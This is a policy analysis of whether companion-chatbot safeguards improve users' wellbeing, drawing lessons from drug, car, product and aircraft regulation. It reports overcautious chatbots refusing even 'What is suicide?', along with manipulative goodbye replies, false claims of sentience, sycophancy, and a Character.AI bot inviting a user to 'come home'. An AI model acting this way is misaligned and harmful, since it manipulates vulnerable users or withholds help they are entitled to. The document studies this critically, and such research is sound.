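An auditor or regulator can check whether an operator has installed the safeguards it promised. But an installed safeguard may not improve the chatbot's replies, and better replies may not leave users better off. Studies of safeguards often measure only whether the safeguards were installed or whether replies improved, and treat that as if it showed that users were better off.

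*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of 29 chatbots, most of which gave emergency resources in response to suicide risk, though they often got the details wrong. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that none of the 29 gave an adequate crisis response. An inspector who checked only for a helpline referral would have passed most of these chatbots despite their inadequate responses.

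### Crisis referrals

A referral helps only if the chatbot notices the risk, the user contacts the service and the service does some good:

people helped per month = N × d × c × b

N is the number of users at risk, d is the share of them the chatbot refers, c is the share of referred users who make contact, and b is the share of users making contact who benefit. Suppose 3,000 Tansy users express suicidal thoughts in a month. If Tansy refers 90 percent of them, 2 percent of those referred make contact, and half of those benefit, the referrals help 27 people. Referring every user at risk would raise the number to 30. Doubling the share who make contact to 4 percent would instead raise it to 54.

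Research on chatbots still finds gaps in their safeguards. In a test by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, OpenAI's health service failed to show its crisis alert in some high-risk cases, according to *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the helpline Crisis Text Line, found no research on whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend. The nearest evidence comes from ResourceBot, an automated tool built to encourage people at risk of suicide to use crisis services. In its follow-up survey, no participant reported having used a crisis service, according to *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*. In separate daily surveys, three people reported using a resource, and only one of them said it was a crisis line. Participants gave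 165 responses when asked why they had not used the services. In 46 percent of these they said they did not think it would help, and in 20 percent that it took too much time and effort. A button that connects the user directly to a helpline, which Adam's Law accepts as one response to an imminent threat, would reduce the effort but would not address doubts about whether the service helps.

People who turn to AI in a crisis may be especially reluctant to call a helpline. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a crisis. Over half had never tried a helpline, while only 7.5 percent had never turned to friends. A chatbot might help more by suggesting a friend first, at least when the danger is not immediate, but nobody has tested this.

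The evidence for b is indirect because it comes from people who chose to call. In *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (2007), Gould, Kalafat and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers and found that they were less suicidal by the end of the call. The study had no comparison group. Zuromski and colleagues report that text-based services reduce young people's distress in the short term, but that the evidence is too limited to say whether the services reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

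Chatbots can also give referrals instead of help. Zuromski and colleagues cite research in which some adults found a chatbot's referral distressing, and another study in which only 4 percent of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice. Some earlier models refused even to answer "What is suicide?" These refusals give some support to Ambrose's worry about overblocking, although they came from companies' own filters rather than a law. A chatbot could score well on a standard that counted only referrals by giving a crisis line number and ending the discussion.

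### Reminders that the user is talking to AI

New York's 2025 law on AI companions requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human and that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm* (2026). The idea is that people become dependent on a chatbot partly because they see it as a person. Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), gives this some support, but it found only a correlation between seeing the chatbot as human and being influenced by it.

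Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study people's relationships with chatbots, argued in February 2026 that compulsory reminders that a chatbot is not human may fail or do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasoning. They cite studies showing that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway. People may confide more because a machine will not judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens attachment. A reminder could also sadden an isolated person whose only support is the chatbot. In the extreme case, someone told that a companion does not exist in this world might want to end their life to join it.

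The best experiment on the first point concerns political persuasion, not companionship. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy. They randomly assigned participants to see no label, a prominent label and banner identifying the chatbot as AI, or the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade them and hide that aim.

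| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion or to how warmly people felt about the chatbot, probably because 98 to 99 percent of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, so they had not overlooked it.

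This supports the claim that a bare label has little effect, and provides no evidence that one harms ordinary adults. But the participants were not lonely people talking to a companion they loved, and they saw the label during one conversation of at most six turns.

A user can also know that Tansy is an AI and still believe that it suffers when they leave. New York's sentence about emotion addresses that belief, unlike the label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs often claimed to be sentient, so the sentence would probably work better if the chatbot also stopped claiming to have feelings between reminders.

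*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) gives some support to the argument about confiding. It found deeper self-disclosure among people who saw AI as non-human but similar to themselves in how it thinks. This is a correlation, though, and confiding a lot may lead people to see the AI as more like them. It is also unclear why reminding users that a chatbot isn't human would make them confide more if they already know this, unless the reminder brings the thought to mind at the right moment.

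The most serious claim, that reminding users they are talking to an AI can contribute to suicide, has very little evidence behind it. *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* discusses Sewell Setzer, who reportedly died shortly after his Character.AI "girlfriend" asked him to "come home" to it. This suggests that he knew it was an AI. Character.AI also displayed a notice at the time that everything its characters said was made up. The case is good evidence that knowing a chatbot is an AI does not protect everyone, but it isn't evidence that a reminder contributed to his death, and the chatbot's invitation looks far more dangerous than the notice.

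The evidence that reminders achieve little is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause harm, but no trial has tested either claim on distressed users of companion chatbots. Timing may matter more than the number of reminders. Laestadius wants researchers to identify when operators should pause reminders, since a three-hour timer triggers them whether the user is discussing homework or suicide. The same sociology paper warns that a chatbot may jar users if it abruptly announces that it is an AI after exchanging romantic messages with them. Putting the reminder in a separate banner might avoid this.

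The results for Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's third group suggest that it is more useful to tell people what the chatbot is trying to do. This disclosure cut the chatbot's influence by about half and led people to rate it 5 points colder, but didn't make them noticeably angrier. A rule could similarly require a companion chatbot to disclose that its operator designed it to encourage longer conversations, if that is true. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce emotional dependence, and the effect could fade as users get used to the message.

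### Breaks and time limits

There is no direct evidence that breaks or daily limits make chatbot users better off. Breaks are meant to interrupt a harmful spiral, and daily limits to leave time for sleep and other people.

Indirect evidence from gambling suggests that a message alone has a small effect. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied an online slot machine that began to show a pop-up after 1,000 consecutive games. About nine times as many players stopped at that point as before the pop-up was introduced, but they were only about 1 percent of those who saw it.

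Actual limits may do more for people who agree to them. In *No More FOMO* (2018), Hunt, Marx and colleagues randomly assigned 143 American students to use social media as usual or to limit themselves to ten minutes a day on each of three platforms. After three weeks, the students with limits were less lonely and less depressed than the others. Compulsory limits have a weaker record. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) examined data from about two billion Chinese gaming accounts and found no sign that a 2019 limit on minors' playing time had reduced heavy gaming. The data covered players of all ages, so the study could have missed an effect on minors alone. Ambrose points out that children can get around a chatbot's limit by opening another account.

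Time limits may also target the wrong behavior. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their use changes, may indicate dependence better than session length. Someone who opens Tansy forty times a day for two minutes each time would never reach a one-hour session limit. *Living with AI Companions* suggests that how people spend their time matters too. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at follow-up, heavier use was not linked to later well-being once the analysis accounted for time spent with other people in person. If so, a teenager whom Tansy locks out after two hours benefits only if they spend the time with friends or on something else worthwhile.

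The chatbot can also discourage users from taking a break. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested replies to users who said goodbye, including "I exist solely for you, remember?" A reminder to rest is unlikely to counter such replies well, so banning them is a sensible addition to any time rule.

Cutting someone off during a crisis is riskier. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes AB 1988, a bill that would require a 20-minute pause after a credible expression of crisis, along with encouragement to seek human support. The pause might prompt a user to call someone, but it might also feel like abandonment, as Morrin worries abrupt endings can. No trial has compared the two effects.

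### Limits on memory

Without memory, a chatbot cannot build up a shared history with the user or carry a delusion from one conversation into the next. No published trial has compared people using chatbots with memory to people using chatbots without it. The closest evidence comes from Salmani and Lewis's simulations, in which chatbot replies became less safe as conversations grew longer. That supports starting a new conversation from time to time, but the simulated user was persistently seeking harmful information rather than company.

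Limiting a chatbot's memory may make it miss a user's decline. Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots struggled when simulated teenagers spread warning signs over several messages. In OpenAI's tests, the model replied more safely when it kept notes about earlier signs of risk. A limit that exempts safety information, as California's does, avoids much of this risk, but a user may still have to explain a bereavement again every evening. The effects of memory would be easy to study, since an operator could switch it off for a random half of willing adults and ask both groups about their friendships and mood three months later.

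### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

An alert brings in someone who can sit with the user or remove a dangerous object, which no chatbot can do. No study has shown how often these alerts prevent harm. The alerts reach only families with linked accounts.

False alarms are likely because imminent danger is rare. Suppose 30 of Tansy's 200,000 teenage users are in imminent danger in a given month, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other users. It would send 27 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so about one alert in eight would be right. Some of the false alerts would concern teenagers who were unhappy but in no immediate danger, and their parents might still be glad to know. Others would concern a song lyric or a school essay. A teenager who gets into trouble over one of those may stop telling the chatbot anything, or move to one that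 doesn't alert parents.

Some parents are a danger to their children. Ambrose worries about children who discuss their sexuality with a chatbot because they feel unsafe doing so at home, and Zuromski and colleagues say research has not adequately addressed how to recognise such cases. Adults' trusted contacts raise a similar problem. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 40 percent of respondents had turned to AI after a distressing event in a relationship. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having problems with.

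Trained staff could check alerts first, but the workload could be heavy. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a mental health chatbot with human follow-up, where 172 of 650 adults with clinical symptoms triggered at least one alert within 30 days. Tansy's users are less ill on average, but even at one-hundredth of that rate, staff would have to check more than 5,000 people each month.

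### Age checks

However accurate an age check is, it helps only if the version for children is safer. Ambrose cites an accuracy rate of 99.3 percent for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a company that estimates age from a photo. At that rate, Tansy would miss 1,400 of its 200,000 teenagers. Treating everyone who looks under 25 as a possible child makes a high rate for teenagers easier to reach, but then many adults have to prove their age. If Tansy wrongly flagged 5 percent of its 1.8 million adults, 90,000 people would have to show a document, take another check or accept the children's version.

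The data that operators collect for these checks can leak. Discord, a chat service, disclosed in October 2025 that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor had handled for age disputes. The danger is greater for chatbots because a leak could connect a person's legal name to conversations about an affair or a suicide attempt. California's law relies first on an age signal from the phone, which exposes less because the operator receives only an age range.

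### Retraining the model, or switching to a safer one

Retraining has the best direct evidence, because it changes every reply and experimenters can easily compare two versions. OpenAI's before-and-after figures and outside tests show that it can improve replies substantially. Some experiments also measured effects on users. The Stanford study of sycophancy, for example, compared people who used a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI to discuss a real quarrel. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin questions whether the study's results show that chatbots are harmful, since that depends on what people would have done without them. But comparing the two versions is the right test for an operator deciding whether to retrain.

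The benefits measured so far are modest. The Stanford study recorded what people intended just after talking, but not whether they made up. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who used colder versions wanted AI companionship less after four weeks, but their mental health showed no clear difference. Nobody has shown that retraining prevents self-harm or psychosis. No published evidence shows how users fare after a company sends sensitive conversations to a safer model, as OpenAI does.

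Retraining can take away something people value. One Reddit user in the study by Zhu and colleagues had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion when an update made it distant. The user knew it was not human but still felt rejected and grieved for it. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, active Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about.

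Abrupt changes to chatbots have already distressed users on a large scale. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority acted against Replika, partly over risks to children, and the company then removed erotic role-play. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) concludes that this sanction, meant to protect children, harmed users who were vulnerable to a mental or relational crisis. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Operators could reduce the shock by announcing changes in advance and making them gradually, unless the old version is dangerous enough to withdraw at once.

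### When users move to another product

A safeguard can make a chatbot safer and still increase harm if it drives people to a worse one. Let r be the share by which it reduces risk for those who stay, m the share who leave, and k the risk of the new product as a multiple of the old one's original risk. The safeguard reduces total harm only if

(1 − m)(1 − r) + m × k < 1

If Tansy's safeguards cut its risk by 20 percent and the rival is three times as risky as Tansy was before them, the benefit disappears once about 9 percent of users switch to the rival. A threefold gap is plausible because the companion apps did much worse than Claude in Liao and colleagues' tests, although counts of bad replies do not translate directly into injuries.

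There is no good evidence on how many chatbot users leave because of safeguards. No published study has followed the teenagers affected by Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for under-18s. The nearest evidence comes from age checks on pornography sites. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) found that after American states required the checks, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 percent, while searches for the largest one that didn't rose by 48 percent. Searches don't measure visits directly, and people may be less willing to replace a companion than a video site. Still, the risk that users will move elsewhere is a reason to apply a rule to small operators as well as large ones, and to prefer safeguards that users barely notice.

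### Requiring evidence of effect

A law that requires a specific safety feature is easy to enforce, but it may keep an ineffective feature in place for years. Adam's Law requires operators to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. These tests are useful, but they do not show whether the features help. A standard could instead specify a result and require operators to show that they have achieved it.

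A test of crisis referral might measure the share of referred users who reach human help. Tansy's operator could randomly show some users a helpline number and others a button that connects them directly, so that everyone still gets a referral. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in contact from 2 to 4 percent, the operator would need about 1,140 users in each group, or roughly one month of referrals. It should also ask willing users a few days later whether they felt better or worse, in case the button leads more people to call but leaves them more distressed.

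The same approach could give operators some freedom to replace a default safeguard. If the law requires a three-hour reminder by default, an operator that thinks a different message works better could use it after showing that users' dependence is no worse, within a margin the regulator set beforehand. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used this kind of test to show that any effect of their AI label on persuasion was smaller than 3.7 points. Without a margin, an operator could run a tiny study, find no significant difference and declare the two messages equal. The operator should also register its measures in advance and publish the result whatever it is, since it has an interest in finding that the less intrusive safeguard works.

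Some rules, such as a ban on encouraging suicide, need no trial. Evidence from users matters most for safeguards that significantly burden them, such as time limits and parental alerts. A legislature could adopt these for two or three years and let them lapse unless the evidence supports renewal. JCOTS proposes a milder step, reviewing the data produced by a chatbot law after one year. That would work only if the law required operators to collect data on how users fare, because counts of referrals or reminders show only that the safeguard was in use.

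## What the record of medicines, cars, household products and aircraft shows

A one-year review like the one JCOTS proposes would be new for chatbot laws, but medicine makers in the European Union already have to justify their products at regular intervals for as long as they sell them. Regulators of cars, household products and aircraft also collect safety data on products after they go on sale, a practice called post-market surveillance. Each industry divides this work differently between companies and regulators, and accidents, lawsuits and official inquiries have shown where each arrangement can fail.

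### Medicines

A company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator, such as the FDA or the European Medicines Agency, accepts that its benefits outweigh its risks. The regulator decides what evidence it needs, and the company runs the trials. Most trials include no more than a few thousand people, so they can miss rare harms. They also tend to leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, who may take the medicine later.

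The company therefore has to keep reporting after approval. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires periodic safety update reports covering the results of all studies, the volume of sales and an estimate of how many people have taken the medicine. The company must also evaluate whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. On the standard schedule, reports are due every six months for the first two years on the market, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that.

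Regulators then check the company's evaluation. When a medicine is sold in several countries, one assessor has 60 days to write a report, the company has 30 days to comment, and a European committee makes a recommendation. The authorities must then decide whether to maintain, change, suspend or revoke permission to sell the medicine.

The schedule now depends more on risk than on age. The European Medicines Agency's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* explains that a binding list sets the report dates for each active ingredient and overrides the standard intervals. Regulators can demand a report at any time. *Predicting the submission frequency of periodic safety update reports* (Gordillo-Marañón, Candore and colleagues, 2024) gives the reasons for requiring more frequent reports, which include a significant change to the product, use by vulnerable patients, and signs of misuse or dependency.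 New ingredients get a six-month interval. When regulators drew up the list in 2012, they gave a 13-year interval to 1,880 of its 3,349 entries, mostly old medicines with no pressing safety issues.

The regulators' workload also affects the schedule. Those 13-year reports would all have come due in 2025, and 1,188 of them remained in 2022. Regulators expected to assess about 868 other entries a year. Gordillo-Marañón and colleagues estimated that raising the total to 1,000 a year would clear the deferred entries by 2038. According to HSF Kramer's *Overview and Legislative Timeline* (2026), new legislation will replace the directive. The European Medicines Agency expects the transition period to last until 2028.

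Drug risks continue to emerge after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32 percent) had a safety event, meaning that the company withdrew the drug for safety reasons, or the FDA issued a safety communication or added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Events were more common among psychiatric drugs and among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on earlier evidence.

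Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, so most of the problems were ones that regulators thought a warning could manage. But Downing and colleagues counted regulators' actions, not injuries, so their figures would not include harms that nobody noticed.

Giving the regulator more power has had unclear results. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared drugs approved before and after a 2007 law that let the FDA require more safety studies. The FDA took a safety action within five years of approval for 20.7 percent of the earlier drugs and 14.4 percent of the later ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a real decline could mean either safer drugs or poorer detection. When the FDA did act within five years, it acted sooner for the later drugs, after a median of 1.8 years instead of 3.1.

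Between scheduled reports, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, and most never do. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that had searched for side effects systematically and compared the results with official reports. In the median study, 94 percent of the side effects had gone unreported. Reporting rates were not always higher for serious side effects. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4 percent of which had been reported to the national monitoring programme.

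Voluntary reports can still reveal a rare and distinctive harm. A few cases of an unusual skin disease, for example, will stand out. They are much worse at revealing an increase in something common. From 1999 to 2004, Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks. A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack had little reason to blame a painkiller. Merck withdrew the drug after a randomised trial of whether it prevented growths in the colon, in which people taking it had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo. In *The Lancet*, Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Depression and suicide are also common enough that a chatbot's contribution could go unnoticed.

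None of these studies isolates the effect of the periodic reports. Routine checks on established drugs may often find little. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 such studies, and in the 22 that measured effectiveness, the drug performed about as well as it had in earlier trials. That supports lengthening the interval between checks if the product stays the same.

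### Cars and automated driving

In the United States, car makers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and don't need approval before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards and buys some cars to test. Makers must recall cars with safety defects and repair them for free, even if the cars meet every standard.

Cars have become much safer under this system. Charles Kahane estimated in a 2015 NHTSA study that technologies such as seat belts and airbags saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. Federal standards don't account for all of those lives, since carmakers introduced some of these technologies before the law required them.

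The recall system's weak point is that makers do not always meet their duty to admit a defect. General Motors fitted millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some of its engineers knew of problems with the switch more than a decade before the company began recalling 2.6 million cars in 2014. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Makers had been sending NHTSA early-warning data on deaths, injuries and complaints since 2003, but NHTSA staff twice considered a formal investigation and decided against it.

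One detail of that case is especially relevant to chatbots. According to the inquiry General Motors commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas, an engineer approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number. Because the records showed the same part in older and newer cars, investigators later struggled to understand why only the older ones failed.

NHTSA concluded that early-warning data would not be enough for cars that partly or wholly drive themselves. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that makers file the data only quarterly and report deaths only if someone has alleged a defect. The data also don't identify which cars have automated driving. In 2021 NHTSA therefore ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The order also covers driver-assistance systems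 that steer and control speed while the driver stays attentive.

Under the version in force since June 2025, a company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. For fully automated cars, it must also report crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, and report certain less serious crashes monthly. It must send an update if important details change.

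Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA extended the deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. Consumer Reports objected that the 2025 version of the order no longer requires reports of some driver-assistance crashes that leave a car needing a tow. That change could hide less serious failures that precede worse ones. Complying with the order takes fairly little work. NHTSA estimates that all companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on it, roughly the work of ten full-time employees.

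The order has helped hold at least one company to account. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging, although the car's video showed it. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million and accept closer supervision. Without the video, Cruise's reports would have been much harder to dispute.

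Crash reports still can't show which system is safest, because the order doesn't require companies to tell NHTSA how far their cars drove with the system on. A company whose cars automatically transmit crash data will also learn of and report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call.

A software recall can reach far more cars than one that requires a visit to a garage, but it may not fix the problem. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and sent the update over the internet. NHTSA had found that foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. Four months after the recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

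### Household products and window-blind cords

For most household products, American law gives industry the first chance to write the standard. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can write a binding rule, but must rely on a voluntary industry standard if following it would adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to comply. To replace a voluntary standard, the CPSC must show that it fails one of these tests. The CPSC must also find that the benefits of its own rule bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that the rule is the least burdensome way to prevent or adequately reduce the injuries.

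After sale, companies must tell the agency promptly if they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The agency also collects death certificates and reports from hospitals and consumers, and can seek a recall.

Window-blind cords show how long deference to industry can last even when the danger is obvious. Small children can strangle themselves by wrapping a cord around their necks or putting their heads through a loop. In 1996 the Window Covering Manufacturers Association adopted a voluntary standard that limited the length of cords, required warnings and eliminated some loops. It revised the standard seven times. The 2018 version finally removed dangerous cords from stock blinds, which makers produce before a customer orders them. It still allowed these cords on custom blinds, which make up 44 percent of units sold.

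The CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022) counts 209 deaths and near-strangulations among children aged eight or under between 2009 and 2021, about 16 a year. At least 100 were deaths, according to Public Citizen's *Window Covering Manufacturers Ass’n v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*. The agency's commissioners voted unanimously to require custom blinds to have no cords, inaccessible cords, or cords no longer than eight inches. They estimated the extra cost at as little as $24 per household about every ten years. Sales of stock blinds had risen after the 2018 change, although some prices had doubled, which suggested that customers would accept safer products.

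The manufacturers sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023). The court accepted the agency's main safety finding. It thought the agency had good reason to conclude that the voluntary standard was inadequate, because customers could choose a corded blind instead of the safer default and could leave off a device meant to hold a loop tight against the wall. It also thought the agency needed no experiment to predict that removing the cord would remove the danger.

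The rule failed for other reasons:

| What the agency did | What the court objected to |
|---|---|
| Based its estimate of benefits on 209 incidents | It never published the underlying reports during the rulemaking, so manufacturers couldn't challenge them |
| Estimated the cost of changing custom blinds | It used prices for stock blinds, which are cheaper |
| Gave companies 180 days to comply | It relied on one manufacturer's opinion, against 401 commenters and its own staff, who had recommended one or two years |

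The agency had withheld the reports partly to protect families' privacy, but the court said it could have removed sensitive details instead. Manufacturers made the serious point that the reports did not give the age of the custom blinds involved, so nobody could tell whether blinds that met the latest standard were still injuring children.

After the ruling, the agency could still correct these faults and try again, as Product Safety Letter's *Court Vacates CPSC Rule on Custom Window Coverings over Process* (2023) notes. Meanwhile, the industry had again revised its own standard, effective June 2024, to eliminate free-hanging cords. The Window Covering Manufacturers Association's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* argues that incidents had steadily declined under the voluntary standard. They may have, but removing dangerous cords from stock blinds alone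 took 22 years.

The Consumer Federation of America points out that a two-year-old died in July 2023, while the court had the rule on hold. That death is weak evidence against the court's decision, because the rule would have covered only blinds made after 30 May 2023, and families keep their blinds for years. The delay in the two decades before the agency acted did more harm.

Congress chose a different approach for infant products. Under a 2008 law, the CPSC turns voluntary standards for products such as cribs into binding ones, and can make them stricter where that would further reduce the risk. The agency doesn't have to make the same findings about costs. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit (2026) rejected a challenge to the agency's rule on infant support cushions.

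### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers need approval before they can sell an aircraft, but their own employees do much of the approval work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and authorises certain employees of the maker to check on its behalf that a design complies. These employees know the aircraft well, and the agency would need many more engineers to replace them. After an aircraft enters service, makers must report serious defects, and the FAA can order airlines to make repairs or stop flying it. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents.

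This system has generally worked very well. American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. But the FAA also approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people (Security Management, *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX*).

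Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and in each crash that sensor gave false readings. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), prepared by the committee's Democratic majority staff, describes how Boeing avoided drawing attention to the software. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who did approval work for the FAA agreed.

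Boeing later raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some of the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know were unaware of this change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about that session, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

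They may have felt unable to speak freely. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees who did this work said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee also concluded in its March 2020 preliminary findings that FAA managers had rejected their own experts' safety concerns.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software because it assumed that a warning to pilots would be enough in the meantime. The second crash came three months later. The FAA had reassessed the risk after an incident, as a recurring assessment should, but it had no risk limit above which it had to ground the aircraft.

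The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe", Good Morning America reports. The FAA replied that its process had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs", according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. In January 2020, a panel appointed by the US transport secretary also defended delegation as effective. The long safety record supports delegation in general, but it does not justify a system in which the people checking the design could know about a dangerous test result without the regulator being told.

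Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA has more control over which of the manufacturers' employees may act on its behalf. The FAA can also take back delegated work, as it did in 2019 when it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. It allowed Boeing to resume issuing some of them only in September 2025.

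### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Who writes the standard | Who judges the product before sale | What regulators check afterwards | What triggers action | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Regulator | Regulator, using the company's trials | Periodic reports and reports of side effects | A due date or a sign of new risk | Harms that are common anyway can escape notice |
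| Cars | Regulator | Maker | Early-warning data, crash reports and sample tests | A defect or a failed test | A maker can know of a defect for years without a recall |
| Household products | Industry, unless the regulator proves its standard inadequate | Usually the maker | Injury reports and company defect reports | A defect, or enough injuries to justify a rule | An obvious hazard can stay on sale for decades |
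| Aircraft | Regulator | Regulator, with much of the work done by the maker's staff | Defect reports and accident investigations | A defect or a crash | The maker's staff may not pass on bad news |

### Schedules for a product that keeps changing

The European schedule for medicines would suit chatbots badly if a regulator copied it directly. Tansy gets a new version every three weeks:

| Time on sale | Interval between reports | Tansy versions released in that interval |
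|---|---|---|
| First two years | 6 months | About 9 |
| Third and fourth years | 1 year | About 17 |
| From the fifth year | 3 years | 52 |

A medicine's active ingredient stays the same, so each report adds to what regulators already know, but evidence about January's version of Tansy may not apply to June's. A chatbot therefore should not get a longer interval between assessments just because it has been on sale for years. Frequent version changes are also a reason not to wait for problems to emerge. In Downing and colleagues' study, the first safety event typically took 4.2 years to appear, and Tansy would go through about 73 versions in that time.

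The European criteria for more frequent reports fit chatbots much better. Tansy has vulnerable users, changes significantly and may encourage dependency, and any of these would justify a short interval for a medicine. A regulator could require a report every six months by default and allow a longer gap only to an operator that had made no major changes and found no new risk.

Regulators could also copy the practice of doing a single assessment for all medicines with the same active ingredient. Many companion apps run on a few companies' models. One assessment of a model's tendency to flatter users or affirm delusions could serve every operator that uses the model, which would save small companies money. Each operator would still have to assess what it had added, such as a character's personality or a memory of past conversations, because these additions can change how the model behaves.

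### Who decides that a change matters

Boeing had a reason to present MCAS, a flight-control feature of the 737 MAX, as a minor addition, since a new function could have meant more certification work and pilot training. California's law gives chatbot operators a similar incentive to judge that their own updates are not substantial. The 737 MAX is a strong argument for having someone other than the operator review that judgment.

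If a regulator had to approve every update, operators could no longer fix faults quickly. The regulator could instead require operators to log every change and the drift it caused. An auditor not chosen by the operator, as in the Gujarat experiment, could then examine a random sample of the updates the operator had classed as minor.

The log would need a separate identifier for every version. Investigators could not match injuries to a particular design when General Motors changed a part without changing its number, or when the ages of the custom blinds were missing. A chatbot operator can avoid this problem with almost no extra work by recording the version, system prompt and safeguards behind each conversation.

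### When an incident should trigger a report

The crash-reporting order for automated driving is the closest existing model for chatbots. It covers software that changes often and requires quick reports of serious events, even if no one has proved a defect. Its low cost also weakens the argument that incident reporting would overwhelm companies.

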